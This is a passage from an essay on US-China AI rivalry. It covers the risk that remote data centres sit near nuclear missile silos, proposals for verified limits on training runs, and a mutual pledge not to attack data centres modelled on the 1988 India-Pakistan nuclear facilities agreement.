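Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for large data centres, but nuclear powers also put missile silos in remote places. In 2021, researchers studying satellite images found new Chinese silo fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. The following year, China's government named Gansu and Inner Mongolia among the hubs of a national plan to build data centres in the west. The data centres and silos aren't necessarily close together, but Chinese officers might have only minutes to work out whether an incoming missile was heading for a data centre or a silo. A remote site is therefore safest if it is also far from nuclear forces.

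Verified limits on AI would reduce the motive for a strike rather than control what happened afterwards. The United States and China could agree on a maximum size for training runs and let inspectors check the largest sites. Neither government seems close to accepting this. KPBS reported that in September 2026, Trump blamed calls for the government to slow AI on a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei argued in his essay that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Global Times dismissed the essay as a plan to contain China.

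Some critics reject limits on AI in principle. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. That potential power also gives each country a reason to cheat on an agreement, and a reason to fear its rival if there is none.

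A promise not to attack data centres would be more modest. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement about nuclear facilities in 1988, and have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, despite several military crises. Neither side has to open its facilities to the other or limit what it builds. The United States and China could list their largest data centres without revealing much, since satellites can already find them. Such an agreement would do little to protect hidden sites, though, and a government might break it if it believed its rival was about to build a decisive weapon.
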